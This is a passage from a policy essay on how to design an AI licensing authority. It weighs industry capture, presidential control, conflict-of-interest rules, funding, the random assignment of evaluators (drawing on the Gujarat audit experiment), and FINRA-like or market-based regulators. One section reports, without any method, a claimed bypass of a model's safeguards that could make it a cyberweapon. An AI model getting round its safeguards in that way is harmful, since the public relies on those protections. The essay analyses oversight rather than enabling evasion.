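This conflict would take a different form in AI. A utility can earn money from one reactor for 60 or 80 years, but a leading developer has to replace its models far more often. Slow licensing would therefore hurt OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as newcomers. A developer could still gain from delay if its newest model were already on sale while its rivals waited for approval. It might then ask the authority to be lenient about problems in that model and to review its rivals' applications thoroughly.

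## Control by politicians instead of companies

Some critics of AI licensing worry more about the president than about the companies. If a company needs the government's consent to release a model, whoever controls the government can demand something in return, or withhold consent from a company they dislike.

Political control differs from capture because an office-holder, not the industry, turns regulation away from the public interest, sometimes at the industry's expense. It also needs different remedies. A ban on later jobs at AI labs would not protect an official who expects the president to fire her for refusing a favour, and job security would not stop an official who hopes to work at a lab.

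### The order against Anthropic

The clearest case so far is the June order that took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thinks the Commerce Department probably used an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes an export licence requirement on one company without the public notice and comment that a new rule would need. The department had sent these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but it had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

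David Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could turn the model into a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and exposed only minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and which also existed in other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

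The government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models. This would be consistent with retaliation, since the Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the order. It would also be consistent with Sacks's account if no other company had refused to fix a serious flaw. The government published no finding that would let an outsider choose between these explanations.

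On either explanation, the order is evidence against a simple account of industry control, because a government that served the industry as a whole is unlikely to have removed a leading developer's newest products from sale. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, an essay critical of licensing, argues that the order may have helped Anthropic by setting a precedent for the licensing it wants. But Amodei had asked for protection against political favouritism only days earlier, and his company lost more than two weeks of sales because of the order.

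One part of the industry could still have used the government against another, but the evidence for this is thin. Amazon stood to lose money from the order because it is a major investor in Anthropic and sells it computing power.

### How favouritism and capture can combine

A president could favour one lab for personal or partisan reasons. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress writes that the administration could block one company's model and approve a competitor's, and that the president or his family might have invested in the competitor. It could also name the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" with early access to new models before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. Both examples are hypothetical, but because the rules are secret, the public might never find out if either happened.

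A lab could also offer political support in exchange for approval. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman is one of Trump's biggest donors, and OpenAI received approval for GPT-5.6 in July. No public evidence connects the donations to the approval, and the administration had first asked OpenAI to restrict the launch. But a company that expects to need approval again has a reason to stay on good terms with the president.

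If the lab proposed such an exchange, and this happened repeatedly, its conduct would fit Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture. If the president demanded the money, economists would call it rent extraction, in which a politician threatens to harm a business and is paid not to. The public could end up with the same unsafe model either way, but an investigator who looked only for lobbying would miss the rent extraction.

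Companies' public statements would not help much in telling the cases apart. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* reported that Sam Altman called the review of GPT-5.6 "a very productive process" and that AI companies now need to keep the government happy. Altman may have meant it, but a developer with another model to submit would have good reason to praise the process anyway. The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision to release the model.

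### Secrecy, arbitrary decisions and speech

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write Trump's AI Action Plan, compared the June order to a ban on a new drug in a country with no drug regulator. In *Leviathan Waking* (Ball, 2026), officials in this imaginary country offer drug companies a voluntary safety review. One company skips it, a few patients go to hospital with side effects, and the government bans its drug indefinitely. The company can't tell whether officials want it to fix these side effects, eliminate all side effects or apologise. Ball complained that the real dispute left him with "no actual policy to criticize". He was about to join OpenAI when he wrote this, as SmarterX noted, so he had an interest in how the government treated AI labs.

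Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but he objects that nobody can check. Londoño, of the Cato Institute, adds that the Food and Drug Administration has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks. In June, by contrast, the government relied on verbal evidence without an expert report.

The same power could affect what people can read. Officials might begin by requiring a model to refuse help with cyberweapons and later require it to avoid certain opinions, as the James Madison Institute warns. If a new model would earn its developer a hypothetical $10 million a day, a month's delay would cost $300 million, while training the model to avoid criticising the president might cost very little. Many companies would make that change to avoid the delay, and users might never learn of it.

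There is no public evidence that the administration has made such a demand through its model reviews, but Conner cites its order against "woke AI" as a reason to expect one. The Cato Institute argues that export controls can restrict speech and access to information far more than pressure over particular content, since they can make an entire model unavailable. *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, by the digital rights group EFF, makes the related argument that the Pentagon's earlier actions violated the First Amendment because the government wanted to punish an uncooperative company.

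### What Trump v. Slaughter permits

Congress has traditionally protected some regulators from presidents by putting a commission in charge instead of a single director. Commissioners serve fixed terms that usually end in different years, so a new president cannot replace them all at once. The law also let the president dismiss them only for cause, usually "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

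In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without alleging any of the statutory grounds for removal. The administration told her only that her service was inconsistent with its priorities, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the dismissal was lawful. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had let Congress protect FTC commissioners from being dismissed without cause.

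The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so he must be able to dismiss the commissioners who exercise it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains. The ruling directly covers only the Federal Trade Commission. But the Court counted writing binding rules for private companies and judging cases against them as executive power, and an AI licensing authority would probably do both. A president could then dismiss a commissioner for refusing to approve an ally's model. Her fixed term would still limit how long she could serve, but it would no longer protect her from being dismissed sooner.

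The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve in a separate case that day, citing the central bank's "distinct historical tradition". A new AI agency would have no such tradition. The three dissenting justices asked why only monetary policy should get this protection, and predicted chaos as courts worked out which other officials had lost it.

The Court also left open whether the president can directly dismiss lower-ranking officials whom a department head appoints. The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary for AI Security would be one of these officials, according to the bill's July text. But protecting the Under Secretary from dismissal would achieve little, because the bill gives the power to suspend a model to the Secretary of Commerce, whom the president can dismiss at any time.

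Congress can still make a commission harder to control. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of commissioners to be present, or requiring more than a simple majority to act. Suppose an AI commission has five members, three from the president's party, and needs four votes to block a model. At least one commissioner from the other party would have to agree, which would make it harder for the president to punish a lab he disliked.

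The president could respond by dismissing both opposition members. The three remaining commissioners could not reach the four votes needed to block a model, so even dangerous ones could be sold. If the law instead required four votes to approve a model, the dismissals would stop all new releases until the Senate confirmed a replacement, which would give the labs a strong reason to press for one. A four-vote rule could therefore help or hurt the industry, depending on whether models can be released when the authority cannot act.

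### A check on the industry or a reward for friends

Officials whom a president cannot dismiss may spend most of their time with the companies they regulate, and voters cannot remove them directly. Political control can break up such a comfortable relationship. The Civil Aeronautics Board stopped protecting the airlines after a new chairman and Congress turned against that protection. But politicians can also push a regulator toward the industry, as Tony Blair did in Britain before the financial crisis.

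Political attention is uneven. A president will notice if officials block a famous model, but probably not if they shorten a test from six weeks to four. White House control might therefore restrain companies in a few prominent decisions and leave them free to influence the technical ones. It also lets a favoured company appeal to the president's staff when the testers rule against it.

CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing center, shows both sides of this trade-off. In November 2026 an Associated Press story carried by ABC News reported that the government had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. The story cited two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Some critics feared that the White House might politicise decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that officials could soften the center's findings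 to please the technology industry.

Others argued that closer ties could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. It needs both, since its budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. OpenAI had also asked policymakers to give the center more funding and support. This is some evidence that not all leading developers want a weak tester, although a company can support a tester that has no power to refuse its models.

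The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI. It said that Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force and asked his science advisers for a report on risks, and that he would ensure continued American leadership. A month earlier, an official had given a more direct explanation in a report by The Information. According to Reuters' summary of that report, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had invited both men to help manage the center.

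Coordination is a plausible reason, because several agencies had been negotiating with the labs and sometimes disagreed. CAISI also had little independence to lose, since the Commerce Secretary already answered to the president. The larger problem is that the center has stopped publishing its reports. If its testers found a model dangerous and the White House approved it anyway, outsiders could not compare the finding with the decision.

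### Limits on the power to block

Published criteria would make both favouritism and retaliation easier to see. Before June, the government and the labs had no agreed scale for judging how serious a method of bypassing a model's safeguards was. A person familiar with the dispute told Axios that such a scale might have prevented the export controls.

Narrow criteria would also help protect speech. The FRONTIER Act's July text defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A president could not easily fit a model's political opinions into that definition, but would have more room to argue about whether a danger was "imminent", which the bill defines only as "present or impending".

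Requiring written reasons would commit officials to an explanation that others could test. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce would need a written finding for a final order. Before a provisional order, the developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. Officials could still write a technical justification for a political decision. The authority would make this harder if it published its testers' conclusions separately, with dangerous details removed, and explained any decision to depart from them. It should do the same for approvals, because a favoured lab has no reason to ask why it was approved.

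Court review has the same gap. A lab can challenge a refusal, but there may be nobody able to challenge an undeserved approval. A lab might also hesitate to sue officials who will review its next model, though Anthropic did sue the Pentagon. The Constitution gives companies some grounds for a challenge. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) suggests that the First Amendment may give some protection to a model's algorithms or outputs, and identifies administrative law as another constraint on licensing.

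Speed matters because a frontier model can lose its lead within months. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company would have 48 hours to ask the government to reconsider a shutdown order, and the government would have to decide within five days, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9917*. The company could then seek court review within 60 days. A reply within a week would have been much faster than Anthropic's negotiations, but the official who issued the order would also decide whether to withdraw it.

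Time limits would do more to prevent indefinite bans than to reduce the harm from shorter ones. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders would lapse after 45 days, but the June restrictions lasted only about two and a half weeks, so the limit would not have ended them any sooner. Even without a renewal, a provisional order followed by a final one could last 135 days, which might be long enough for a rival to release a better model. Without a limit, though, officials could leave a model banned indefinitely because nobody wanted to take responsibility for lifting the ban.

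A president could also avoid all these safeguards by using a different law. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* argues that a new statute would achieve nothing if the administration kept the open-ended export control power it used in June. The FRONTIER Act would close this route for catastrophic risk, but officials might still use it by citing some other reason. Conner therefore wants disclosure and court review for any restriction on a model, whatever authority the government uses. He also suggests letting Congress override such decisions, but a president could veto the override, and Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to overturn the veto.

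## Rules on staff, funding and the choice of evaluator

Published criteria and court review protect a developer from hostile officials, but they do much less to prevent favouritism by an official who hopes to work for the developer, or leniency by an evaluator whom the developer chose and paid. To address these problems, legislators can restrict where officials work and what they own, change who pays for testing, and take the choice of evaluator away from the developer. The evidence is best for the choice of evaluator, because researchers tested a reform in a randomised experiment on polluting factories in India.

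### Cooling-off periods and a small pool of experts

A cooling-off period makes a job at a lab worth less to an official, so she has less reason to trade leniency for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab would pay her $400,000 a year more than her next-best employer, and that she plans to retire in five years. The job is worth an extra $2 million to her with no ban, $1.6 million with a one-year ban and $1.2 million with a two-year ban. The effect might be larger in AI than in banking, because labs' plans change so fast that few officials would rely on an informal promise of a job two years away.

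The ban would probably be too narrow if it covered only companies whose applications an official had handled, because patent examiners were also generous to other potential employers near the firm that eventually hired them. But a ban covering OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would close off many of the jobs a tester is best qualified for.

Strict rules could therefore shrink an already small pool of recruits. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) expect people who can run scientifically valid tests on frontier models to be the scarcest resource after access. Suppose an authority needs 40 testers, and 60 qualified people would take the job without restrictions. If a two-year ban deters half of them, the authority has to fill ten posts with people who can't test a frontier model well. Those ten would rely more on the developers' explanations,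 so a rule meant to prevent one kind of capture could encourage another.

A ban might also remove a useful incentive. SEC lawyers who later joined private firms had won more for the agency than their colleagues, perhaps partly to impress future employers. The studies of patent examiners and SEC lawyers are only indirect evidence for or against a ban, because they measured only how officials behaved when industry jobs were open to them.

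The authority could reduce these drawbacks by setting different rules for different jobs. An official who grants licences or negotiates release conditions can offer a developer the most in return for a future job, and could face a two-year ban on working for any leading developer. A tester could face a shorter employment ban, plus a longer ban on representing a lab before the authority. The longer ban would barely limit her if she wanted a technical job, but would stop her from using her contacts at the authority on a lab's behalf.

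The authority could also pay people while they wait. If ten testers left each year and each received $250,000 for a year's wait, this would cost $2.5 million a year. That is a quarter of CAISI's current budget, but it would be a small part of what an authority able to license frontier models would need.

### Shares, pay and rotation

Requiring officials to sell their shares in a lab needs little experimental support, because officials who hold shares gain or lose money when their decisions change the shares' value. If the shares are not yet traded on a stock exchange, the lab could buy them back, but a generous price would itself be a favour, so an independent valuer would have to set it. A blind trust, in which someone else manages an official's investments without telling her what they are, would not help as long as she knew it still held the lab's shares.

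The rule would also have to cover shares she does not yet own. Before she started work, she and the lab could both confirm in writing that the lab had not promised to restore any shares she gave up. If she sold $3 million of shares and their price then doubled, she would have missed a $3 million gain, which is more than a decade's government pay.

Higher pay would help the authority recruit and keep testers, and would give them more to lose if they were dismissed for misconduct. But it probably deters misconduct only alongside supervision. Di Tella and Schargrodsky found that higher wages reduced corruption in hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high (cited in Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). An AI authority that raised salaries without re-examining a sample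 of its decisions might pay lenient officials more without making them stricter.

No public salary scale is likely to match a leading lab's pay, so Nguyen and colleagues propose making evaluation a distinct profession, with stable careers and scholarships that students repay by working in government. They also want conflict-of-interest rules that stop people from using the work as a route to a job at a lab. Such a programme would take years to produce experienced testers, but the authority would need some on its first day.

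Rotation moves examiners between companies before they grow too close to the people they supervise, and it might also expose errors. When state and federal examiners took turns at the same American banks, the banks that federal examiners judged unusually harshly were more likely to get into trouble later. This is better evidence for a second opinion than for rotation, because the two groups worked for different agencies.

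Rotation also wastes what examiners have learned about a lab. An examiner may need months to learn how a lab trains and monitors its models, and during that time the lab's staff can steer her more easily. With three leading developers, an examiner who moved every two years would return to the first lab after four years away.

After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, three former SEC chairmen asked Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress left this requirement out of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Gujarat, the Indian state where Duflo and colleagues ran their experiment, limited audit firms to three consecutive years at the same factory. False reports were still common because the factory chose the next auditor.

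### Who pays for the testing

Congress could fund the authority from general taxation. No developer would then directly control its budget, but developers could lobby to keep it small. Politicians, whose campaigns the industry may help to finance, could cut the budget if they disliked one of the authority's decisions.

Charging companies for each application would protect taxpayers but make the authority depend on its applicants. Suppose it needs $90 million a year, charges $15 million for each application, and receives two a year from each of three labs. A lab that held back both its applications would remove a third of the authority's income. Washington Mutual supplied half that share of its regulator's income. The authority might have to lay off testers it would need when the lab applied again. The NRC's annual fees reduce this problem, because reactor owners owe them whether or not they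 apply for anything.

Under a pooled levy, every developer above a certain size would pay a share of its revenue into a common fund, which would pay the authority or its outside evaluators. A lab could then no longer punish an evaluator by withholding its fee. If the developers' combined revenue were $100 billion, a levy of 0.1% would raise $100 million, ten times CAISSI's budget.

The evaluators would still depend on the industry as a whole. If the labs had to renew the fund every year, they could jointly demand concessions, such as shorter tests. Congress could prevent this by fixing the levy for several years, although the money might run short if testing became more expensive.

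The makeup of the board that controls the fund also matters. At FINRA, which Hassabis uses as his model, governors who represent the public must outnumber those from the industry. Nguyen and colleagues report continuing concern about "composition drift", in which the public members' conflicts of interest change over time and pull the board away from public priorities.

One proposal would split the funding by task. AI companies would pay for shared testing tools that every evaluator could use, but none of their money would go toward writing the standards. Nguyen and colleagues would assign the evaluations to institutions with a record of serving the public interest, and suggest pairing RAND's security researchers with a civil liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

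They would also put multiyear funding and access to models, including unreleased ones, into the same agreement, so that a lab could not quietly withdraw either. This would address a weakness of the pooled levy, under which a lab could pay on time and still give the evaluators very little to test. The plan's harder problem is finding neutral money for the standards. Congress could supply it, but that would bring dependence on politicians. Donors could also supply it, but METR's critics already object that some donors have invested in the labs.

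### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories that could cause heavy pollution to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. In an experiment by Duflo and colleagues, factories in the control group paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory in the sample, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

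The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on all 473 factories that needed these audits around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, 2009 and 2010, 240 factories carried on as before. The researchers randomly chose the other 233 for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory could not refuse.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
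- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Toward the end of the second year, the college staff re-tested a sample of factories in both groups so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with what was coming out of the pipes and chimneys. The last two rows of the table cover particles in boiler smoke. "Just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.

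| | Factory chose and paid its auditor | Random assignment and central payment |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | about 29% | about 5% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to re-tests | 19% | 14% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, but auditors under the new system still placed far too many particle readings just below the limit. Better auditors joining the new system cannot explain the improvement, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the factories the researchers had assigned to them.

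About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system, a 28% reduction according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. J-PAL, a research network the researchers belong to, describes this as a fall in both air and water pollution. In the original study, the reduction in water pollution was large, but the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories in the control group also account for part of the average difference.

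Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, probably because the regulator mainly punished extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. An honest report on an AI model would probably have a similarly limited effect if the authority rarely acted on what it learned.

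The experiment cannot show which of the four parts mattered most, because every factory in the new system received all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that they helped. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the re-testers might eventually collude with the auditors. They tentatively estimated benefits of $7,300 per factory and costs of $1,300.

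Gujarat adopted the main reforms across the state in 2015. According to 3ie's *Improved Gujarat's third-party environmental audit norms*, the new scheme combined random allocation, a predetermined fee and re-checks by experts, and cited the study. Software now picks the auditor, so officials have no say in the choice either. During the experiment, the central fund held money the researchers had raised, but since 2015 the factories have paid a fixed amount themselves. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence for an industry-financed pool in AI.

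India's government extended random assignment of auditors to its national Environment Audit Rules in August 2025. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that the rules also bar auditors from projects where they have financial, family or past consulting ties. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that unclear lines of authority and a lack of transparency could still undermine the auditors' credibility.

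### Who would choose an AI model's evaluator

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, each of the largest developers would hire its own licensed verifier, which is closer to Gujarat's old system than to its new one. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the bill leaves the Under Secretary for AI Security to write the verifiers' conflict-of-interest and funding rules later. Gujarat also certified its auditors before the experiment, required them to renew their certification every two years and could decertify those who cheated. These safeguards did not stop false reporting while the factories were the auditors' customers.

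Such a bill would be closer to the reformed system if the government assigned the verifier and the verifier had a legal right of access to the model and to the developer's records and staff. Both changes are necessary, because a developer assigned a strict verifier might give it as little access as possible, and one that chose its own verifier could safely promise full access to a lenient one.

Anthropic's legislative proposal partly addresses both evaluators' access and their assignment. Evaluators would receive the developer's unredacted risk report and access to its most capable models. If an evaluator did not get enough time or access, one enforcement option would let the agency prohibit the developer from releasing further models until it corrected the problem. Anthropic is more tentative about assignment. It recognises the danger of "evaluator shopping" and suggests that agencies could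 rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones, particularly in high-stakes cases. Otherwise each developer would hire its own evaluator. Pooled funding and cooling-off periods for evaluators' staff are also optional.

A proposal before the Massachusetts senate would likewise have developers hire their own evaluators, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Amodei has described private evaluation under government inspection as a "regulatory markets" approach. Suppliers in a market benefit from pleasing their customers, so the approach would work much better if the government hired the evaluators instead of the lab.

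Companies that issue bonds usually pay the agencies that rate them, and Nguyen and colleagues consider this the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. One agency was paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

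Still, an AI authority could not copy the Gujarat experiment exactly. A large difference between two technicians' readings from the same chimney suggests that one of them was careless or dishonest, but competent AI evaluators may honestly disagree about whether a model is dangerous. If the authority paid bonuses for matching a second evaluator's conclusion, evaluators might give the answer they expected their colleagues to give. It would be safer to repeat narrow, well-defined tests and check whether each report described the evidence accurately.

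### When five evaluators have conflicts of interest

Gujarat had plenty of auditors. In 2009, 42 firms audited the factories in the study, and more firms wanted to join the new system than it could use. Frontier AI has very few qualified evaluators, and most of them have some connection to a lab.

Suppose an authority has licensed five evaluators, each able to evaluate one model at a time, and three labs, X, Y and Z, submit models in the same month. The conflicts in this example are invented.

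| Evaluator | Conflict of interest | Labs it could review |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | X, Y, Z |
| B | Earns consulting fees from X | Y, Z |
| C | Owns shares in Y | X, Z |
| D | Its main donor has invested in X, and its lead tester recently left Z | Y |
| E | Relies on free computing from X and is negotiating a contract with Y | Z |

With no conflicts, the authority could match evaluators to labs in 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 ways. The conflicts leave only 12 of those, and X knows that its evaluator will be A or C. Suppose the draw assigns A to X. If a rotation rule stops A from reviewing X the following year, only C is left, and X has a year to prepare for it.

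X could then offer C a consulting contract or hire its lead tester. Either move might disqualify C, leaving nobody eligible to review X's model. The authority would have to waive one of its rules or delay the release, and X would argue that the delay was not its fault. A lab could therefore use strict conflict rules to remove the evaluator it feared most. Re-testing would make the shortage worse, because a second opinion on all three models would take six evaluators.

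The authority could ease the problem by treating some conflicts as less serious than others. It might always disqualify evaluators who own shares in a lab or consult for it, but allow E to review X if E disclosed the free computing. It could screen people as well as organisations. Anthropic's definition of independence applies partly to the individuals who conduct the review, so D could review Z if its lead tester took no part. To stop labs from creating conflicts on purpose, the authority could require them to get its permission before hiring from a licensed evaluator or giving it a contract.

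Longer assignments would reduce the time evaluators spend learning each lab's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when a client's affairs are complex. But the authority would then draw evaluators less often, and each evaluator would have longer to become friendly with the lab's staff.

Government testers could step in when no private evaluator was eligible. Anthropic accepts that government testers might eventually replace private evaluators altogether. Labs could then no longer choose their evaluator, but the government would have to recruit its testers from the same small group of experts and persuade them to accept its rules on shares and later employment.

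## Dividing authority among several bodies

Rules about jobs, shares and funding make a single authority harder to influence. Legislators could instead split its power among several bodies, so a developer that won over one would not control the outcome. Whether this helps depends on how many bodies have to agree.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has a 30% chance of winning over each of three bodies, independently of the others. If a release needs approval from all three, its chance of winning over all of them is 0.3³, or about 3%. If the developer can choose which body to apply to, the chance that it can win over at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Requiring all three approvals can also hurt newcomers, because an incumbent that wants to block a rival's model has to win over only one body. Bodies that recruit from the same labs and read the same company reports are far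 from independent, so real designs would protect less than this example suggests.

### FINRA and its record

FINRA, the industry-funded body on which Hassabis bases his plan, is a self-regulatory organisation that makes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms under the SEC's supervision. Firms must belong to it, and it can fine, suspend or expel them. The SEC has to approve its rules and can rewrite them. A firm can appeal a penalty to the SEC and then to a federal court.

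A private regulator could avoid two weaknesses of a government authority. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, estimates that a high-quality AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, which Congress would not let a civil servant earn. He also argues that the president could not dismiss a private board, whereas *Trump v. Slaughter* lets the president dismiss the heads of most agencies.

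In 1996 the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor had failed to oversee the Nasdaq stock market adequately, and that the dealers who set prices there had exercised undue influence over its regulation. The SEC ordered 14 changes, including substantial public representation in the predecessor's governance. FINRA's board now has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry.

On 2 November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let industry governors outnumber public ones by one or two seats (Bureaucracy Times, *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement*, 2026). FINRA argues that its predecessor gave up Nasdaq in 2006, which removed the original conflict, and that professional staff, not governors, control enforcement decisions. Both points have some force, but if the SEC agrees, the industry will regain a majority it lost because of its own misconduct. Industry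 figures can also hold senior posts without a majority. The board's chair is the chief operating officer of Raymond James, a brokerage firm (Randall, *FINRA reelects Curtis as chair, adds small-firm voice in Gettenberg*, 2026).

Critics think FINRA is too lenient. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, quotes Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement, as saying that some large brokerages find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than proper compliance. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", but applied the label to none in the first year. SLCG, a consulting firm, found at least 13 that it thought deserved it. SLCG may not be neutral, because it advises firms involved in securities litigation. Nobody has compared FINRA with a government agency doing the same job. Some legal scholars complain instead that FINRA has become so much like a government agency that it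 has lost the benefits of being private.

### Who would sit on an AI board

Hassabis would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers on his board. Thomas sets out a more detailed design:

- Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three.
- Developers would elect the industry governors together, so that no company had a seat of its own.
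- A new governor would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independent ones. The supervising agency could veto the choice.
- Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

The double approval is meant to produce independent governors whom the industry respects, but it also lets the industry veto candidates. On a board of seven independent and five industry governors, three industry votes could block any independent candidate. Developers could reject the strictest candidates for years without breaking a rule. If two of the seven independents came to share the industry's outlook, the developers would have a 7–5 majority.

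Under Thomas's proposal, the supervising agency would decide which developers the rules cover, because existing members might set the scope to suit themselves. It could also give the board a deadline for a new rule, write its own if the board's response was inadequate, and punish developers directly. These powers would restrain the board only if the agency had its own experts. The administration's reported plan would give the job to the SEC, which knows how to supervise such bodies but can't evaluate a model for biological threats. Thomas would build the supervisor from CAISI's testing staff and keep it in the Commerce Department, though he accepts that its approach would change with the party in power.

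He would fund the body through a charge on companies that sell computing power, within limits set by law. No developer could then threaten to withhold a large share of the budget. But Google both sells computing power and builds frontier models, so the separation would be incomplete.

Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input. Officials also circulated a draft order to create a self-regulatory body, but the effort stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Kahn notes that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, objected that Hassabis's plan would start as voluntary and wanted a precise timetable for making it compulsory. Steele's *Financial Crises Teach Us* (2026) accepts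 such a body only as one part of AI regulation.

### Letting developers choose their regulator

FINRA has no competitors. Hadfield and Clark have advocated "regulatory markets" since 2019. Under their proposal, described in *Regulatory Markets* (2026), the government would license several private regulators, and every developer would have to hire one. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be one of the regulated companies.

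The government would decide what the regulators had to achieve and let them choose the methods. To reduce the risk of biological weapons, for example, it would set a date by which every frontier developer needed a contract with a licensed testing company. A government expert group would license companies whose methods gave high confidence that a model could not help attackers make listed toxins. Developers could compare the companies on cost and efficiency, and switch if they found a better one. A company whose methods stopped meeting the government's standard could lose its licence.

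The best argument for this design is that someone has to invent better tests, and private regulators could raise investment to do so. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, adds that officials could credibly threaten to close one regulator if others could take its clients. She thinks private regulators would probably be no more likely to be captured than a public one, and perhaps less likely, because a private regulator caught cheating would lose its whole business.

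That threat has to outweigh the profit from being lenient. Suppose an honest regulator earns π a year from one developer, and could attract n developers by easing its tests. Let r be the rate at which it discounts future profits, and p the yearly chance that the government discovers the leniency and revokes its licence. Honesty is worth π/r and leniency is worth nπ/(r + p), so honesty pays at least as well only if

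p ≥ (n − 1)r

With three developers and a discount rate of 10%, the government would need at least a 20% chance each year of catching a lenient regulator. Officials would have to re-test models themselves rather than wait for accidents, because a poor test for biological weapons might go unnoticed for decades. Re-testing would require many of the experts that the private market was supposed to supply.

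Hadfield and Clark acknowledge most of these problems. They cite the credit-rating agencies before 2008 and the FAA's supervision of Boeing as cases in which governments relied on private judgement and failed to oversee it. They also warn that two or three developers may be too few to support competing regulators. Frontier AI has three leading developers. If all three chose the same lax regulator, officials might hesitate to revoke its licence because doing so would disrupt the whole frontier at once. Hadfield and Clark suggest capping each regulator's market share, but limiting each to one leading developer would leave little room for competition.

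Before he joined the White House, Dean Ball proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government commission would license several private bodies to set standards and audit developers once a year. A developer that earned a certificate could not be sued for harm that customers caused by misusing its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

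Ball expects some developers to look for the most lenient body, as Countrywide did when it changed bank supervisors. Under his proposed remedy, if companies A and B both used lenient regulator C and one of B's models caused a disaster, the commission could revoke C's licence, and A would lose its legal protection too. Each company would therefore have a reason to avoid a regulator that accepted careless clients.

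How well this works depends on how much the protection is worth. If leniency saves A $40 million a year and losing protection would cost it $100 million, A will avoid C only if it thinks the yearly chance of revocation is above 40%. Ball's plan also gives no one the power to stop a release. A developer that could not get a certificate could release its model anyway and accept the ordinary risk of lawsuits. To limit conflicts of interest in the private bodies, Ball suggests rules on share ownership and recent employment, plus a cap on the proportion of staff from the industry.

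### A public-interest group with the regulator's powers

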